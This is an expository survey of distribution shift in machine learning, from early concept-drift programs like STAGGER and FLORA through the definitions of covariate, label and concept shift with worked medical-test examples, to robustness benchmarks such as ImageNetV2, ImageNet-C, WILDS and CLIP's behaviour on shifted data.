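Economists had been working on a closely related problem, samples that are not random, since the 1970s. Wage data, for example, cover only people with jobs. Those who could earn little may decide not to work, so a model fitted to workers can misjudge what everyone else would earn. In 1979 James Heckman published a method that estimates each person's chance of being in the sample and then uses this estimate to correct the wage equation. Lenders face the same problem because they learn whether applicants repay only if they accept them.

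Hand observed that economists and medical statisticians had studied such selection intensively, while classification researchers seemed to have little interest in it. In *Rejoinder*, his answer to the published replies, he added that statisticians had good tools for both selection and drift, but that classifiers rarely included them.

Within machine learning, Schlimmer and Granger built a program called STAGGER that could follow a concept as it changed. It received descriptions one at a time, such as "small, blue, square", and predicted whether each was a positive case before learning the correct answer. For every feature it kept two weights:

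LS = P(feature present | positive) / P(feature present | negative)

LN = P(feature absent | positive) / P(feature absent | negative)

If a feature occurs in 30% of positive cases and 10% of negative ones, LS is 3 and LN is 0.7 / 0.9, or about 0.78. Seeing the feature triples the odds that a case is positive, and not seeing it multiplies the odds by 0.78. STAGGER started with the overall odds, multiplied them by one weight for each feature, and predicted "positive" if the result was above 1.

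It also tried combining features when it made mistakes. After predicting "positive" for a negative case, it tried joining two features with AND, and after missing a positive case, it tried OR. It adopted only combinations that predicted better than their parts, and it stored the parts in case they were needed again.

Suppose the positive cases used to be those that were small or circular, and are now those that are blue or green. Large blue squares start to arrive labeled positive, and STAGGER gets them wrong. Each one raises the LS of "blue". STAGGER also forms a new OR combination after each positive case it misses, and one of these will be "blue or green". Because "small or circular" now performs worse than when the program adopted it, the program discards it and restores its parts, "small" and "circular".

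In *Beyond incremental processing*, Schlimmer and Granger (1986) tested their program STAGGER on a sequence of three concepts. Its accuracy fell immediately after each change, and it then found the new definition. A program that reacts to every error would also react to noise, but STAGGER's accuracy held up when they gave random labels to a quarter of the positive cases.

STAGGER recovered more slowly when it had more than four times as much training on each concept, because the new cases had to outweigh a longer record. Schlimmer and Granger were pleased with this result, since animals also give up long-trained habits slowly. In a deployed system it would be a drawback, because the program would adapt most slowly after a long period of success.

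Widmer and Kubat's program FLORA, which they described in a journal article in 1996, avoided this by forgetting. It kept only a window of recent cases and a description that fitted them. One version adjusted the window after each case:

- If recent accuracy was below 70% and falling, or the description had become too complicated for the cases it covered, the program suspected a change and dropped the oldest 20% of the window.
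- If the description was stable, the window stayed the same size, or shrank by one case if the description was extremely stable.
- Otherwise the window grew by one case.

When Widmer and Kubat changed the concept after every 40 cases, accuracy dropped sharply but soon returned to nearly 100%. A later version of their system stored old descriptions, which helped it recover faster when earlier concepts returned. It was far from perfect at recognising them, and usually stored between four and seven descriptions for only three concepts.

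Both programs needed the correct answer immediately after each prediction, which Hand's bank could not have supplied. The tests were also artificial and remained so for a long time. *The AQ Methods for Concept Drift* surveys experiments from the mid-1990s onwards that still used STAGGER's small world of shapes and colours.

### Neglected, or studied at the margins?

Overall, it is fairer to say that researchers studied environmental change at the margins than that they left it out. STAGGER appeared in the first volume of the journal *Machine Learning*, and Hand cites a 1998 special issue of the journal on concept drift. By then, theorists had derived limits on how fast a concept could change and still be learned, and economists had a working correction for selected samples.

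But these groups had little contact with one another and used different terms. Economists wrote about sample selection, Hand about population drift, machine learning researchers about concept drift, and Torralba and Efros about dataset bias. Someone searching for earlier work under one of these terms could easily miss the rest.

Researchers largely neglected environmental change when they evaluated their systems. Specialists in drift tested programs on changing data, but researchers writing ordinary papers on classification had no need to, so the size of the performance losses stayed unknown even where measuring them would have taken an afternoon.

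### From the margins to the centre

In 2009 Joaquin Quiñonero-Candela and three co-editors published *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, a collection that gave several areas of this research a common name. It included research on reweighting training cases, a method the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira had analysed in 2000. The book did not change the field's habits by itself, since Torralba and Efros were still complaining about them two years later.

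Success on the benchmarks gave a stronger push. Dietterich reports that the error rate in a well-known image recognition contest fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 6.7% in 2014, and that the word error rate of Google's speech recognition fell from 23% to 8% between 2013 and 2015. Results like these encouraged companies and governments to consider AI for driving, surgery, share trading, power grids and weapons. People can easily tolerate a bad film recommendation, but a mistake in these new uses could kill people or cause a blackout. Dietterich argued that the technology was not yet robust enough for them. Eric Horvitz had already spoken on AI in the open world as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in 2008, and Dietterich's own presidential address in 2016 was on robustness.

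In the same year, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which named robustness to distributional shift as one of five practical research problems. One example was a cleaning robot that learns its work in an office and then moves to a factory floor, where the same behaviour could be dangerous. They wanted such a robot to behave safely there and to recognise that its surroundings were unfamiliar.

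## Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

The cleaning robot that moves from an office to a factory can fail in different ways. The factory may have more greasy floors, which the robot already cleaned badly in the office. What it learned about floors is still true, but it needs more practice on greasy ones. Alternatively, white powder on the floor may have always been spilt sugar in the office but be a caustic chemical in the factory. In that case, something the robot learned is now false, and more practice on sugar would not help.

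### Two ways to factor a distribution

One can write the probability p(x, y) of features x together with label y as a product in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x) = p(y) × p(x | y)

Here p(x) is how often an input occurs, and p(y | x) is the probability of each answer for a given input. In the other version, p(y) is how often each answer occurs, and p(x | y) is how often each input occurs among the cases with that answer. With p for the source and q for the target, the definitions are:

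- Covariate shift: q(x) differs from p(x), but q(y | x) = p(y | x). "Covariate" is the statistician's word for an input feature.
- Label shift, also called prior shift: q(y) differs from p(y), but q(x | y) = p(x | y).
- Concept shift: q(y | x) differs from p(y | x), whether or not the mix of inputs changes as well.

The definitions of label shift and concept shift overlap. By Bayes' rule, p(y | x) = p(x | y) × p(y) / p(x), so a change in how common the answers are normally changes p(y | x) too, and every label shift could strictly be called a concept shift. The term "label shift" is more useful whenever p(x | y) has stayed the same, because the old data then still show what inputs go with each answer, and only the frequencies of the answers need correcting.

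### Three worked examples

As an example of covariate shift, suppose a model gets 5% of cases wrong in group A and 20% in group B. Group A supplies 80% of the cases in the source but only 30% in the target. If the kinds of cases within each group stay the same, the total error rises from 8% to 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 20% = 15.5%, even though the error rate in each group is unchanged. The camera that moved to a place with more dusk photographs had the same problem.

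Label shift can be illustrated with a medical test that has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, where the test result is the only input. Doctors first use the test where 10% of patients have the disease. Of 1,000 patients, it flags 90 of the 100 who are ill and 90 of the 900 who are healthy, so half of the positive results are correct. The doctors then use the same test where only 2% have the disease. Of 1,000 patients, it now flags 18 of the 20 who are ill and 98 of the 980 who are healthy, so only 18 of the 116 positive results, or 15.5%, are correct.

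Concept shift would occur in the place with 10% prevalence if a new illness arrived that had the same symptoms and also triggered the test. If specificity fell to 60%, the test would still find 90 of the 100 patients with the original disease, but it would also flag 360 of the other 900, so only 20% of positive results would be correct. A hospital's sepsis alarm had a similar problem when Covid-19 arrived in 2020.

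| Per 1,000 patients | Original setting | Disease becomes rarer | New illness arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Correct positive results | 90 | 18 | 90 |
| False positive results | 90 | 98 | 360 |
| Chance that a positive result is right | 50% | 15.5% | 20% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% | 63% |

Accuracy alone would not reveal the label shift. The test is correct for 90% of ill people and 90% of healthy people, so its accuracy is 90% whatever the proportion of each. Once doctors know the new prevalence, which they can sometimes estimate without new diagnoses, they can work out what a positive result now means and keep using the test. The new illness requires a different remedy, such as a second test that tells the two illnesses apart.

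The new illness also changes the inputs, raising the share of positive results from 18% to 45%. But concept shift can leave the inputs unchanged. When Schlimmer and Granger redefined the positive cases for STAGGER, it received the same shapes and colours with different labels.

### What causal direction suggests

Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) argued in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* that knowing what causes what can help a developer guess which kind of shift to expect. They assumed that the process that turns a cause into its effect does not usually depend on how often each cause occurs. If the causes become more or less frequent, p(effect | cause) should stay the same.

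Sometimes the features cause the label, as when a model predicts from a genetic sequence how a cell will splice it (cut out some pieces and join the rest). The sequences differ between species, but evolution may have left the basic splicing machinery much the same. If so, p(x) changes between species but p(y | x) does not, which is covariate shift.

Sometimes the label causes the features. When somebody writes a 7, their intention to write that digit produces the image that a program has to read. If the program is deployed in a district with more 7s in its postcodes, people there will presumably write their 7s in the same way, so p(x | y) stays the same and the result is label shift. Medical tests have the same causal structure, since the disease causes the test result.

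Medicine has many examples of both covariate shift and label shift. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) gives the example of predicting heart disease over the next ten years from a patient's age and whether they have diabetes. If the model moves from a general practice to a diabetes clinic, more patients will have diabetes, and more will develop heart disease as a result. This is covariate shift, even though heart disease has become more common, because the risk for a given age and diabetes status is the same. When a model detects strokes on brain scans, the condition it predicts causes the features it uses, so a move from an ordinary hospital to a specialist stroke centre should bring label shift.

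The type of shift affects which performance measures remain reliable. Calibration depends on p(y | x), so a model that gave the right probability for every input will still do so after covariate shift, although its AUC may change. AUC depends on p(x | y), so it stays the same after label shift, but calibration gets worse.

Schölkopf and colleagues proved no theorems and did not test their idea on shifting data, but they did test a related prediction about semi-supervised learning, in which a program gets unlabelled inputs in addition to its labelled training cases. The extra inputs should be useless if x causes y, because they then contain no information about p(y | x), but they may help if y causes x. In one set of published results, extra inputs reduced the error on all seven data sets where the label was a cause of some features (p = 0.016, the lowest value that seven data sets can give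 in a two-sided test of this kind). There was no significant gain on nine data sets where the features were causes (p = 0.65). The team sorted the data sets by its own judgement, though before the analysis. The results are decent support for the premise, but only weak evidence that real environments change one factor at a time.

Schölkopf and colleagues also warn that the old model may no longer be the best choice even if p(y | x) is stable. With limited data, a learning method tends to pick a simple rule that fits well where training cases are plentiful. In the two-group example, the rule may fit group B poorly because only a fifth of the training cases came from that group.

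Their argument covers the simplest case, with one cause, one effect and no hidden factor that influences both. Many models use both causes and effects as inputs. For example, a model that predicts a disease might use a patient's age, which may contribute to the disease, and a cough, which results from it. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) shows that covariate shift then requires that moving to a new setting doesn't directly change the effects, as a different way of recording coughs would. According to *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), a retrospective on this research, many classifiers predict causes from effects. Causal reasoning gives little reason to expect covariate shift for these classifiers, although researchers have concentrated on it.

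### Why inputs alone cannot identify the shift

Suppose that the clinic has no diagnoses yet and sees only test results. The share of positives has risen from 18% to 45%. At least three explanations fit:

- Other clinics now refer people because they have already tested positive. This is covariate shift. A positive result is still right half the time, and accuracy is 77%.
- The disease has spread to about 44% of patients. This is label shift. A positive result is right 87.5% of the time, and accuracy is still 90%.
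- The new illness has arrived. This is concept shift. A positive result is right 20% of the time, and accuracy is 63%.

Each explanation predicts exactly 450 positive results per 1,000 patients, so testing more people would not show which one is correct. The clinic needs some diagnoses, or outside knowledge such as a report of an epidemic.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even someone who knew the source distribution and the distribution of target inputs exactly could not, in general, work out a classifier's accuracy in the target without assumptions about the shift that leave only one possible q(y | x). Covariate shift and label shift are both assumptions of this kind, but Garg and colleagues show that for two overlapping classes with bell-shaped distributions, they give different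 error estimates for every classifier.

Unlabelled inputs can still rule out some explanations. The test flags 10% of the healthy and 90% of the ill, so under label shift it must flag between 10% and 90% of all patients. If 95% of results were positive, label shift alone could not be the explanation. No such check can refute covariate shift, because it allows any mix of the inputs that occurred in the source. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) points out that if the inputs did not change at all, an estimate of the change based on them would be zero, however much the answers had changed.

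Different kinds of shift can change the inputs in similar ways, so it is risky to assume one kind. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music streaming service. In one simulation, the share of users who listened little and were more likely to leave increased. In another, a failed step in the data pipeline recorded zero activity for a random half of users, although they were listening as much as before. Recorded activity fell in both simulations. In the second, a recorded zero no longer meant that the user had lost interest, so the software fault looked like concept shift.

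The team then estimated the model's F1 score without using the new labels. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines sensitivity with the share of flagged users who leave. The table gives the average error of each estimate.

| What happened | Estimate assuming covariate shift | Estimate assuming a recording fault | Estimate assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| More inactive users | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
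| Failed pipeline step | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Both together | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.06 |

Each method worked well when its assumption was true, but worse than assuming no change when it was false. When both changes happened at once, the real score moved by only 0.06, so assuming no change worked better than either method.

### New classes, unfamiliar inputs and mixed shifts

The definitions fit some cases badly. Suppose a classifier trained on dogs and cats receives a picture of a fox. Tamang and colleagues count this as concept shift, which makes sense if the fox looks like a dog, because a picture that certainly showed a dog before may now show a fox. One could also call it label shift, because the frequency of foxes has risen from zero while dogs and cats look the same as before. But corrections for label shift rely on what each answer looked like in the source, which had no foxes. Either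 way, the classifier will get every fox wrong because "fox" is not among its answers. If it had an 8% error rate on dogs and cats, and a tenth of the new pictures show foxes, its error rate rises to 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 100% = 17.2%.

Familiar classes can also appear in unfamiliar inputs. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a model trained on pictures of dogs on grass and then shown a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. They call this covariate shift because the animal is still a dog. But people know that from their general knowledge of dogs. If nothing like the picture occurred in the source, p(x) is zero there and the source data leave p(y | x) undefined. Garg and colleagues therefore add a condition to covariate shift, that every target input could also have occurred in the source.

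Without that condition, the calculation for the two groups no longer works. Suppose that 30% of target cases come from a new group C, and the rest are divided between A and B as before. Groups A and B together contribute 0.7 × 8% = 5.6 percentage points of error. Group C may contribute anything from 0 to 30 points, so the total error is between 5.6% and 35.6%.

Often several things change at once. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) considers a disease whose frequency at each age can change, while the symptoms of ill and healthy people of each age stay the same. If the disease becomes more common only among the old, an old patient with a cough is more likely to have it, so p(y | x) has changed. People with the disease are also older on average, so p(x | y) has changed too. This is neither covariate shift nor label shift, but it is still tractable because the relation of symptoms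 to age and disease is constant. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance* generalises this idea to "sparse joint shift", in which the label and a few features may change together while the other features keep the same relation to them. A developer then has to assume that only a few features shift with the label.

### Which kind dominates in tabular data

With labels from both settings, we can work out how much of a drop in performance comes from changes in the inputs and how much from changes in p(y | x). *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) sets out the usual two-step calculation. The first step switches to the new mix of inputs but keeps the old p(y | x), and the second switches to the new p(y | x). For the medical test and the new illness, the error rate rises from 10% to 23.2% after the first step and to 37% after the second. The calculation therefore attributes 13.2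 points of the increase to covariate shift and 13.8 to concept shift, although a single event caused all of it.

For the rarer disease, the error rate goes from 10% down to 6.9% and back up to 10%, so a pure label shift appears as two changes that cancel out. The part of the change attributed to new answers can therefore include label shift.

The old p(y | x) is also unknown for inputs that the source lacks. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) developed a version of the calculation that gets around this by comparing answers on a shared distribution, which gives each input a weight proportional to

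p(x) × q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)]

An input that makes up 4% of cases in both the source and the target gets about 20 times the weight of one that makes up 4% of the source and 0.1% of the target. The method attributes only the difference in answers on this shared distribution to concept shift, and the rest to changes in the inputs.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied this method to real tables of data in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, the study behind a test collection called WhyShift. They used three data sets from the US census and two on traffic, and mostly compared one state or city with another. Among 169 pairs in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points, they attribute most of the loss to changed answers in 80% of pairs according to their introduction, and in 87.2% according to their results section. They chose seven settings to show the range:

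| Prediction and shift | Accuracy lost (points) | Share due to changed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Long taxi ride, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income above $50,000, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Change of address, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Severe road accident, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance, New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
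| Income above $50,000, mostly younger to mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

Liu and colleagues created the last of these by sampling the age groups in different proportions, because the natural comparisons had not provided an example of strong covariate shift.

They suspect that unrecorded variables explain much of the concept shift. Suppose that among people with the same age, education and job, 60% of those who speak English well earn over $50,000, compared with 20% of those who do not. If 90% of such people speak English well in one place, 56% of them earn over $50,000. If only 20% do in another place, the figure is 28%. Without a language variable, p(y | x) differs between the two places, which is concept shift. With the variable included, p(y | x) is the same in both and only the mix of inputs differs, which is covariate shift. If language also affects which jobs people take,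 the distribution of recorded inputs changes too, and *Learning When the Concept Shifts* (2024) studies hidden variables that produce both kinds of shift.

These proportions are invented, but Liu and colleagues did add English proficiency to their income model. They had compared California with Puerto Rico and found that the relation between inputs and income differed most among college-educated people in fields such as management, finance and teaching, where language might matter. Adding the variable reduced the loss of accuracy from 10.3 points to 2.1. It made no significant difference to the loss between California and South Dakota, so which variable to add depends on the target.

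The finding that concept shift dominates is convincing for the places and tables studied, but it is unclear how far it extends. The 169 pairs all have large losses, the data come only from economics and transport, and the share attributed to concept shift may include some label shift, since high incomes are rarer in Puerto Rico. In five popular tests that train a model on the largest demographic group and apply it to the smallest, Liu and colleagues found that the model did almost as well as one fitted to the smallest group, so there was little concept shift in those tests. They also expect concept shift to be rarer for images, because people usually choose the label by looking at the image itself, so little relevant information is missing.

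Most later work has come from the same team or started from its conclusion. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, a 2024 revision covering 60,000 model configurations, again found concept shift most prevalent, but on five data sets that the team chose itself. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) reports that changes in the role of a few features often explain much of the drop in performance on tabular tasks. This fits the English proficiency example but does not show how common concept shift is.

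### Sudden, gradual and recurring change

Covariate shift dominates in only one of the table's natural settings, which is also the only one that compares two periods instead of two places. One example can't show that covariate shift generally dominates over time. Changes over time also differ in pace, which is independent of the kind of shift. Leest and colleagues attribute changes in a population to events, trends and seasonality, which roughly match the usual division into sudden, gradual and recurring change.

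A population can change suddenly, as Instacart's customers did, or gradually, like the applicants at Hand's bank. If the mix of groups A and B moved from 80/20 to 30/70 by one percentage point a month, the error rate would rise by 0.15 points each month. With 10,000 labelled cases a month, the measured error rate has a margin of error of about half a point, so the increase over the first three months would be hard to distinguish from chance.

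When change recurs, old cases become useful again, so Widmer and Kubat's later program stored its old descriptions. For example, a shop's sun cream may sell out in July and sit on the shelf in January. For a model that does not receive the date, this is concept shift twice a year. If the developer adds the month as an input, the relation between inputs and answers can stay the same, and only the month changes. This requires training data that cover a full year, because a model trained on data from January to June has no examples from July.

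## Robustness and how it is measured

A shop that adds the month to its model's inputs has prepared for one shift it knew about. Developers cannot foresee every shift, so they also want to know a model's robustness, which is how well its performance will hold up under changes they did not plan for. Researchers have measured robustness in several ways, which can rank the same models differently.

### Target accuracy, drop and effective robustness

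The most direct measure is accuracy on the target. Another is the drop, which is source accuracy minus target accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give an example in which the two measures rank two models differently. One model scores 80% on the source and 75% on the target, and the other scores 90% and 76%. The second is slightly more accurate on the target, but it drops 14 points while the first drops 5.

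Taori and colleagues proposed a third measure, effective robustness. It is the amount by which a model's target accuracy exceeds what its source accuracy would lead one to expect:

effective robustness = target accuracy − trend(source accuracy)

The trend is a line fitted to ordinary models, which are trained without any special attempt at robustness. Suppose ordinary models that score 76% on the source usually score 63% on the target, and those that score 92% on the source usually score 85%.

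| Model | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Drop | Trend predicts | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76% | 63% | 13 | 63% | 0 |
| B | 76% | 70% | 6 | 63% | 7 |
| C | 92% | 85% | 7 | 85% | 0 |

C is the best choice for use on the target because it will make the fewest mistakes there. B is the better model to study for ways to make models robust. Its drop is about the same as C's, which is normal for a model as accurate as C, but models as accurate as B usually have a larger drop.

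A training method can raise a model's effective robustness while lowering its accuracy. Taori and colleagues tested image classifiers on video, scoring each one on its worst frame among several that look almost the same to people. Models trained to resist adversarial examples had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one such test. But for a common network called ResNet-50, this training lowered accuracy on the worst frames by 8.5 points on average. Effective robustness was still positive because the models lost so much accuracy on ordinary frames that the trend predicted even lower accuracy on the worst ones. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is target accuracy with the method minus target accuracy without it.

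### ImageNetV2, a rebuilt test set

ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that researchers have used as a benchmark since about 2010. Recht and colleagues rebuilt its test set and that of CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, they gathered candidate images from the photo-sharing site Flickr, as the original makers had done, and kept to a similar upload period. At least ten online workers looked at each candidate, and the share who picked it as an example of its class was its selection frequency. The team chose 10,000 images whose selection frequencies matched those of the original test set and called the new set ImageNetV2.

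Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. The best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, went from 56.5% to 44.0%. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and a straight line described the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

For a model with 76% on the old test set, this gives 64%.

The result depended heavily on how the team picked images from the candidates. Average accuracy on the matched version was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set, but it was 2.1 points higher when they instead took the ten most frequently selected images in each class. Both versions came from the same pool, and the team had checked the labels in both. The 14-point difference was about as large as the spread in accuracy among nearly all the neural networks they tested.

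Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the matching itself had also biased the comparison. A selection frequency based on ten workers depends partly on chance, so an image that 60% of all workers would pick may well get eight votes out of ten. Many Flickr candidates were poor examples of their class, so images that got enough votes to match were often less recognisable than their votes suggested. After they measured the frequencies again and corrected for the bias, only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained, give or take 1.5.

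This makes the models look less fragile than the original result did, since most of the drop in accuracy came from images that people also recognised less readily. ImageNetV2 is a good test of how accuracy changes when a second careful team collects the same kind of data. It doesn't test how well a model will work in a new hospital or a new decade, because Recht and colleagues tried hard to avoid such differences.

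### ImageNet-C and artificial corruption

Other researchers change the images deliberately. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a test that applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's test photographs, each at five strengths. The corruptions include noise, motion blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression. The objects and labels stay the same, so any change in accuracy is due to the corruption alone.

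Some corruptions are harder than others, so the score compares each model with AlexNet. For each kind of corruption,

corruption error = sum of the model's five error rates / sum of AlexNet's five error rates

The mean corruption error is the average over all 15 kinds of corruption, expressed as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. ResNet-50 scored 76.7, so it made roughly 23% fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images. On clean images it made 45% fewer, with an error rate of 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%. Hendrycks and Dietterich also computed a version that first subtracts each model's clean error rate, to compare how much errors increase under corruption. By that measure, the networks of the ResNet generation were no more robust than AlexNet.

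ImageNet-C is easy to run, and anyone can repeat it exactly. But its designers chose the corruptions and weighted them equally, so the mix doesn't match what any real camera produces. Taori and colleagues tested 204 models under 213 conditions and found that robustness to artificial changes at best weakly predicted robustness to seven natural shifts. Robustness to some corruptions may not even carry over to others. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier experiments in which training on one kind of blur did not prepare a network for other kinds, and they discouraged developers from training on the corruptions in their test.

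### WILDS and Wild-Time

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a collection of ten data sets, assembled with specialists in several fields, with shifts that occur in practice. Some test a model on data from hospitals, cameras or users that were absent from training. In others, the same groups appear in the training and test data, and the score is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. The table shows seven of the ten.

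| Task | Shift | Score without shift | Score with shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect tumours in tissue images | New hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Identify animals in wildlife photographs | New cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Find heads of wheat in photographs | New places and times | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Classify land use from satellite images | Later years, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Rate the sentiment of product reviews | New users, 10th percentile | 71.9 | 53.8 |
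| Detect toxic comments | Worst demographic group | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| Complete computer code | New projects | 75.4 | 67.9 |

The scores are accuracies, except for the wildlife photographs, where the score is F1 averaged over species.

The figure for "without shift" has to account for how difficult the target data is. The wheat model was trained mainly on European fields, and its target includes North American ones. If wheat grows more densely in the target, the task would be harder there for any model, even one trained on local photographs. Comparing European with North American accuracy would then attribute a difference in difficulty to the shift. Koh and colleagues instead took two models, one of which was trained with some data from the target, and tested both on the same target photographs. They did the same for the satellite images.

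They could not do this everywhere. The tumour figures compare images from different hospitals, so part of the 23-point gap could reflect harder images at the new hospital. The 36-point gap for toxic comments is the difference between average accuracy and accuracy for the worst group. It shows how unevenly the model performs across groups, not how much accuracy it lost by moving to a new setting.

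WILDS is much closer to real use than ImageNet-C, but it cannot show how often shift does harm, because Koh and colleagues included only data sets on which performance fell substantially. They left out several that had real shifts but no appreciable drop in performance, including driving scenes from different locations and Yelp reviews from different users and years.

In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) applied the same kind of selection to changes over time. For six tasks, they trained models on earlier years and tested them on later ones. Accuracy at identifying gender from American high-school yearbook portraits fell from 98.0% on the years up to 1970 to 79.5% on later ones. The AUC for predicting deaths in hospital fell from 0.91 to 0.73. The abstract gives an average drop of 20%, but the six drops in the main results average 11.5 points, or about 15% of the starting scores.

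Performance did not always decline steadily with time. The yearbook models did better on portraits from 1991 to 1996 than on those from 1981 to 1986, perhaps because some older styles had returned. It is therefore risky to judge how well a model performs from its age alone.

Wild-Time and WILDS both include a land-use task adapted from the same collection of satellite images, but accuracy falls by 4 points in Wild-Time and by 16 in WILDS. Wild-Time reports the average over all regions, while WILDS reports the worst region and leaves a longer gap between the training and test years. A figure for the accuracy lost to shift therefore means little unless the reader knows which regions or groups it covers.

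### Accuracy on the line

Before these tests, theory offered only a loose connection between source and target accuracy. A typical bound has the form

|source accuracy − target accuracy| ≤ distance between the distributions

If the distance is 0.2, a model with 76% on the source may score anything from 56% to 96% on the target.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) plotted target accuracy against source accuracy for more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbour to large neural networks. On many shifts, the points lay almost exactly on a line. The fit is usually measured by R², which is 1 if all points are on the line and 0 if the line explains none of the variation. R² was 0.997 for a rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set, 0.996 for ImageNetV2 and 0.984 for the WILDS satellite images. Using more source data, training for longer or changing a model's settings moved the model along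 the line but not off it.

The points form a straight line only if the accuracies are first put on a stretched scale, on which going from 98% to 99% counts for more than going from 50% to 51%. Recht and colleagues had suggested a simple model that produces such a line. Each classifier has a skill s, and each image has a difficulty. The difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If a classifier is more likely to be right the further its skill exceeds the difficulty, its accuracy works out as

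accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Let σ be 1 in both settings and let the mean difficulty rise from 0 in the source to 0.53 in the target. A classifier with skill 1 then goes from 76% to 63%, and one with skill 2 goes from 92% to 85%, as models A and C did in the first table. A classifier with skill 0 falls from 50% to 35%. The images have become harder by the same amount for all three, yet the drops are 15, 13 and 7 points. This is why a smaller drop does not by itself show that a model has any special robustness.

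Recht and colleagues offered this only as an illustration, and nobody can directly measure an image's difficulty in this sense. Where a line does hold, though, a developer who has tested a few models on labelled target cases can predict another model's target accuracy from its source accuracy alone. In such cases, ordinary progress on the source has also brought progress on the target, even if a gap remains.

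### Where the line fails or reverses

On the WILDS tumour images, Miller and colleagues found no linear relationship between a model's accuracy at the source hospitals and its accuracy at a new one. Models with about 95% accuracy at the source hospitals ranged from 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. A hospital that bought one of these models because of its source accuracy would be taking a large risk.

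Some artificial changes also break the linear relationship. When Miller and colleagues added plain random noise to CIFAR-10 images, R² was only 0.44. When they gave the noise the same correlations between pixels as the photographs, R² rose to 0.93. This agreed with their theoretical model, in which a line appears if the shift preserves the overall pattern of variation in the inputs. They had no general rule for predicting which natural shifts would do so.

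The relation can even run backwards. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, report several data sets on which models with higher source accuracy had lower target accuracy. A spurious feature is one way to get this result. Suppose that the colour of a tissue stain happens to match the diagnosis at the source hospital but not elsewhere:

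| How much the model relies on stain colour | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 85% | 85% |
| Somewhat | 90% | 80% |
| Heavily | 95% | 70% |

These invented figures show the danger that concerns Teney and colleagues. Researchers commonly pick the model with the highest source accuracy and report its performance in the target. Here they would pick the model that does worst in the target and never discover that the other two do better. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) identifies noisy data as another pitfall.

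These exceptions do not refute Miller and colleagues, who had reported some of them. But they mean that a developer needs to test several models on labelled target cases before relying on a linear trend. Measuring effective robustness requires the same tests, because it compares a model with the trend, which must therefore be clear.

### Why CLIP rose above the trend

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned to match images with captions from the web. To use it as a classifier, a user writes a short description of each class, and CLIP picks the description that fits the image best. It can classify ImageNet or CIFAR-10 photographs without being trained on those datasets. It attracted attention because it did much better on shifted test sets than models trained on ImageNet.

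Varied training data was an obvious explanation. In Taori and colleagues' comparison, which predates CLIP, training on larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that gave effective robustness on several natural shifts. The gains were small, mostly one or two points, and size alone did not guarantee them. Of two networks trained on the same 300 million images at Google, one had an effective robustness of 1.1 points and the other −0.2.

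Miller and colleagues' results suggest a second reason. On the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set, two versions of CLIP were slightly above the line. Networks trained on ImageNet and then applied to CIFAR-10 without further training were higher above it, although ImageNet is much narrower than CLIP's training data. Neither CLIP nor these networks had trained on the source data, so they could not have learned patterns that hold only in CIFAR-10's original images, and they lost less when those patterns disappeared. Adjusting CLIP to the source data, even by training only a final layer, moved it back towards the line.

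The web data may also have helped CLIP simply because it already contained images like the "shifted" test images. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION, a huge public collection of captioned web images used to train open versions of CLIP. They easily found blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures like those in ImageNet-C, so ImageNet-C is hardly a shift for a model trained on such data. They also cite evidence that LAION overlaps with test sets of sketches and other unusual styles.

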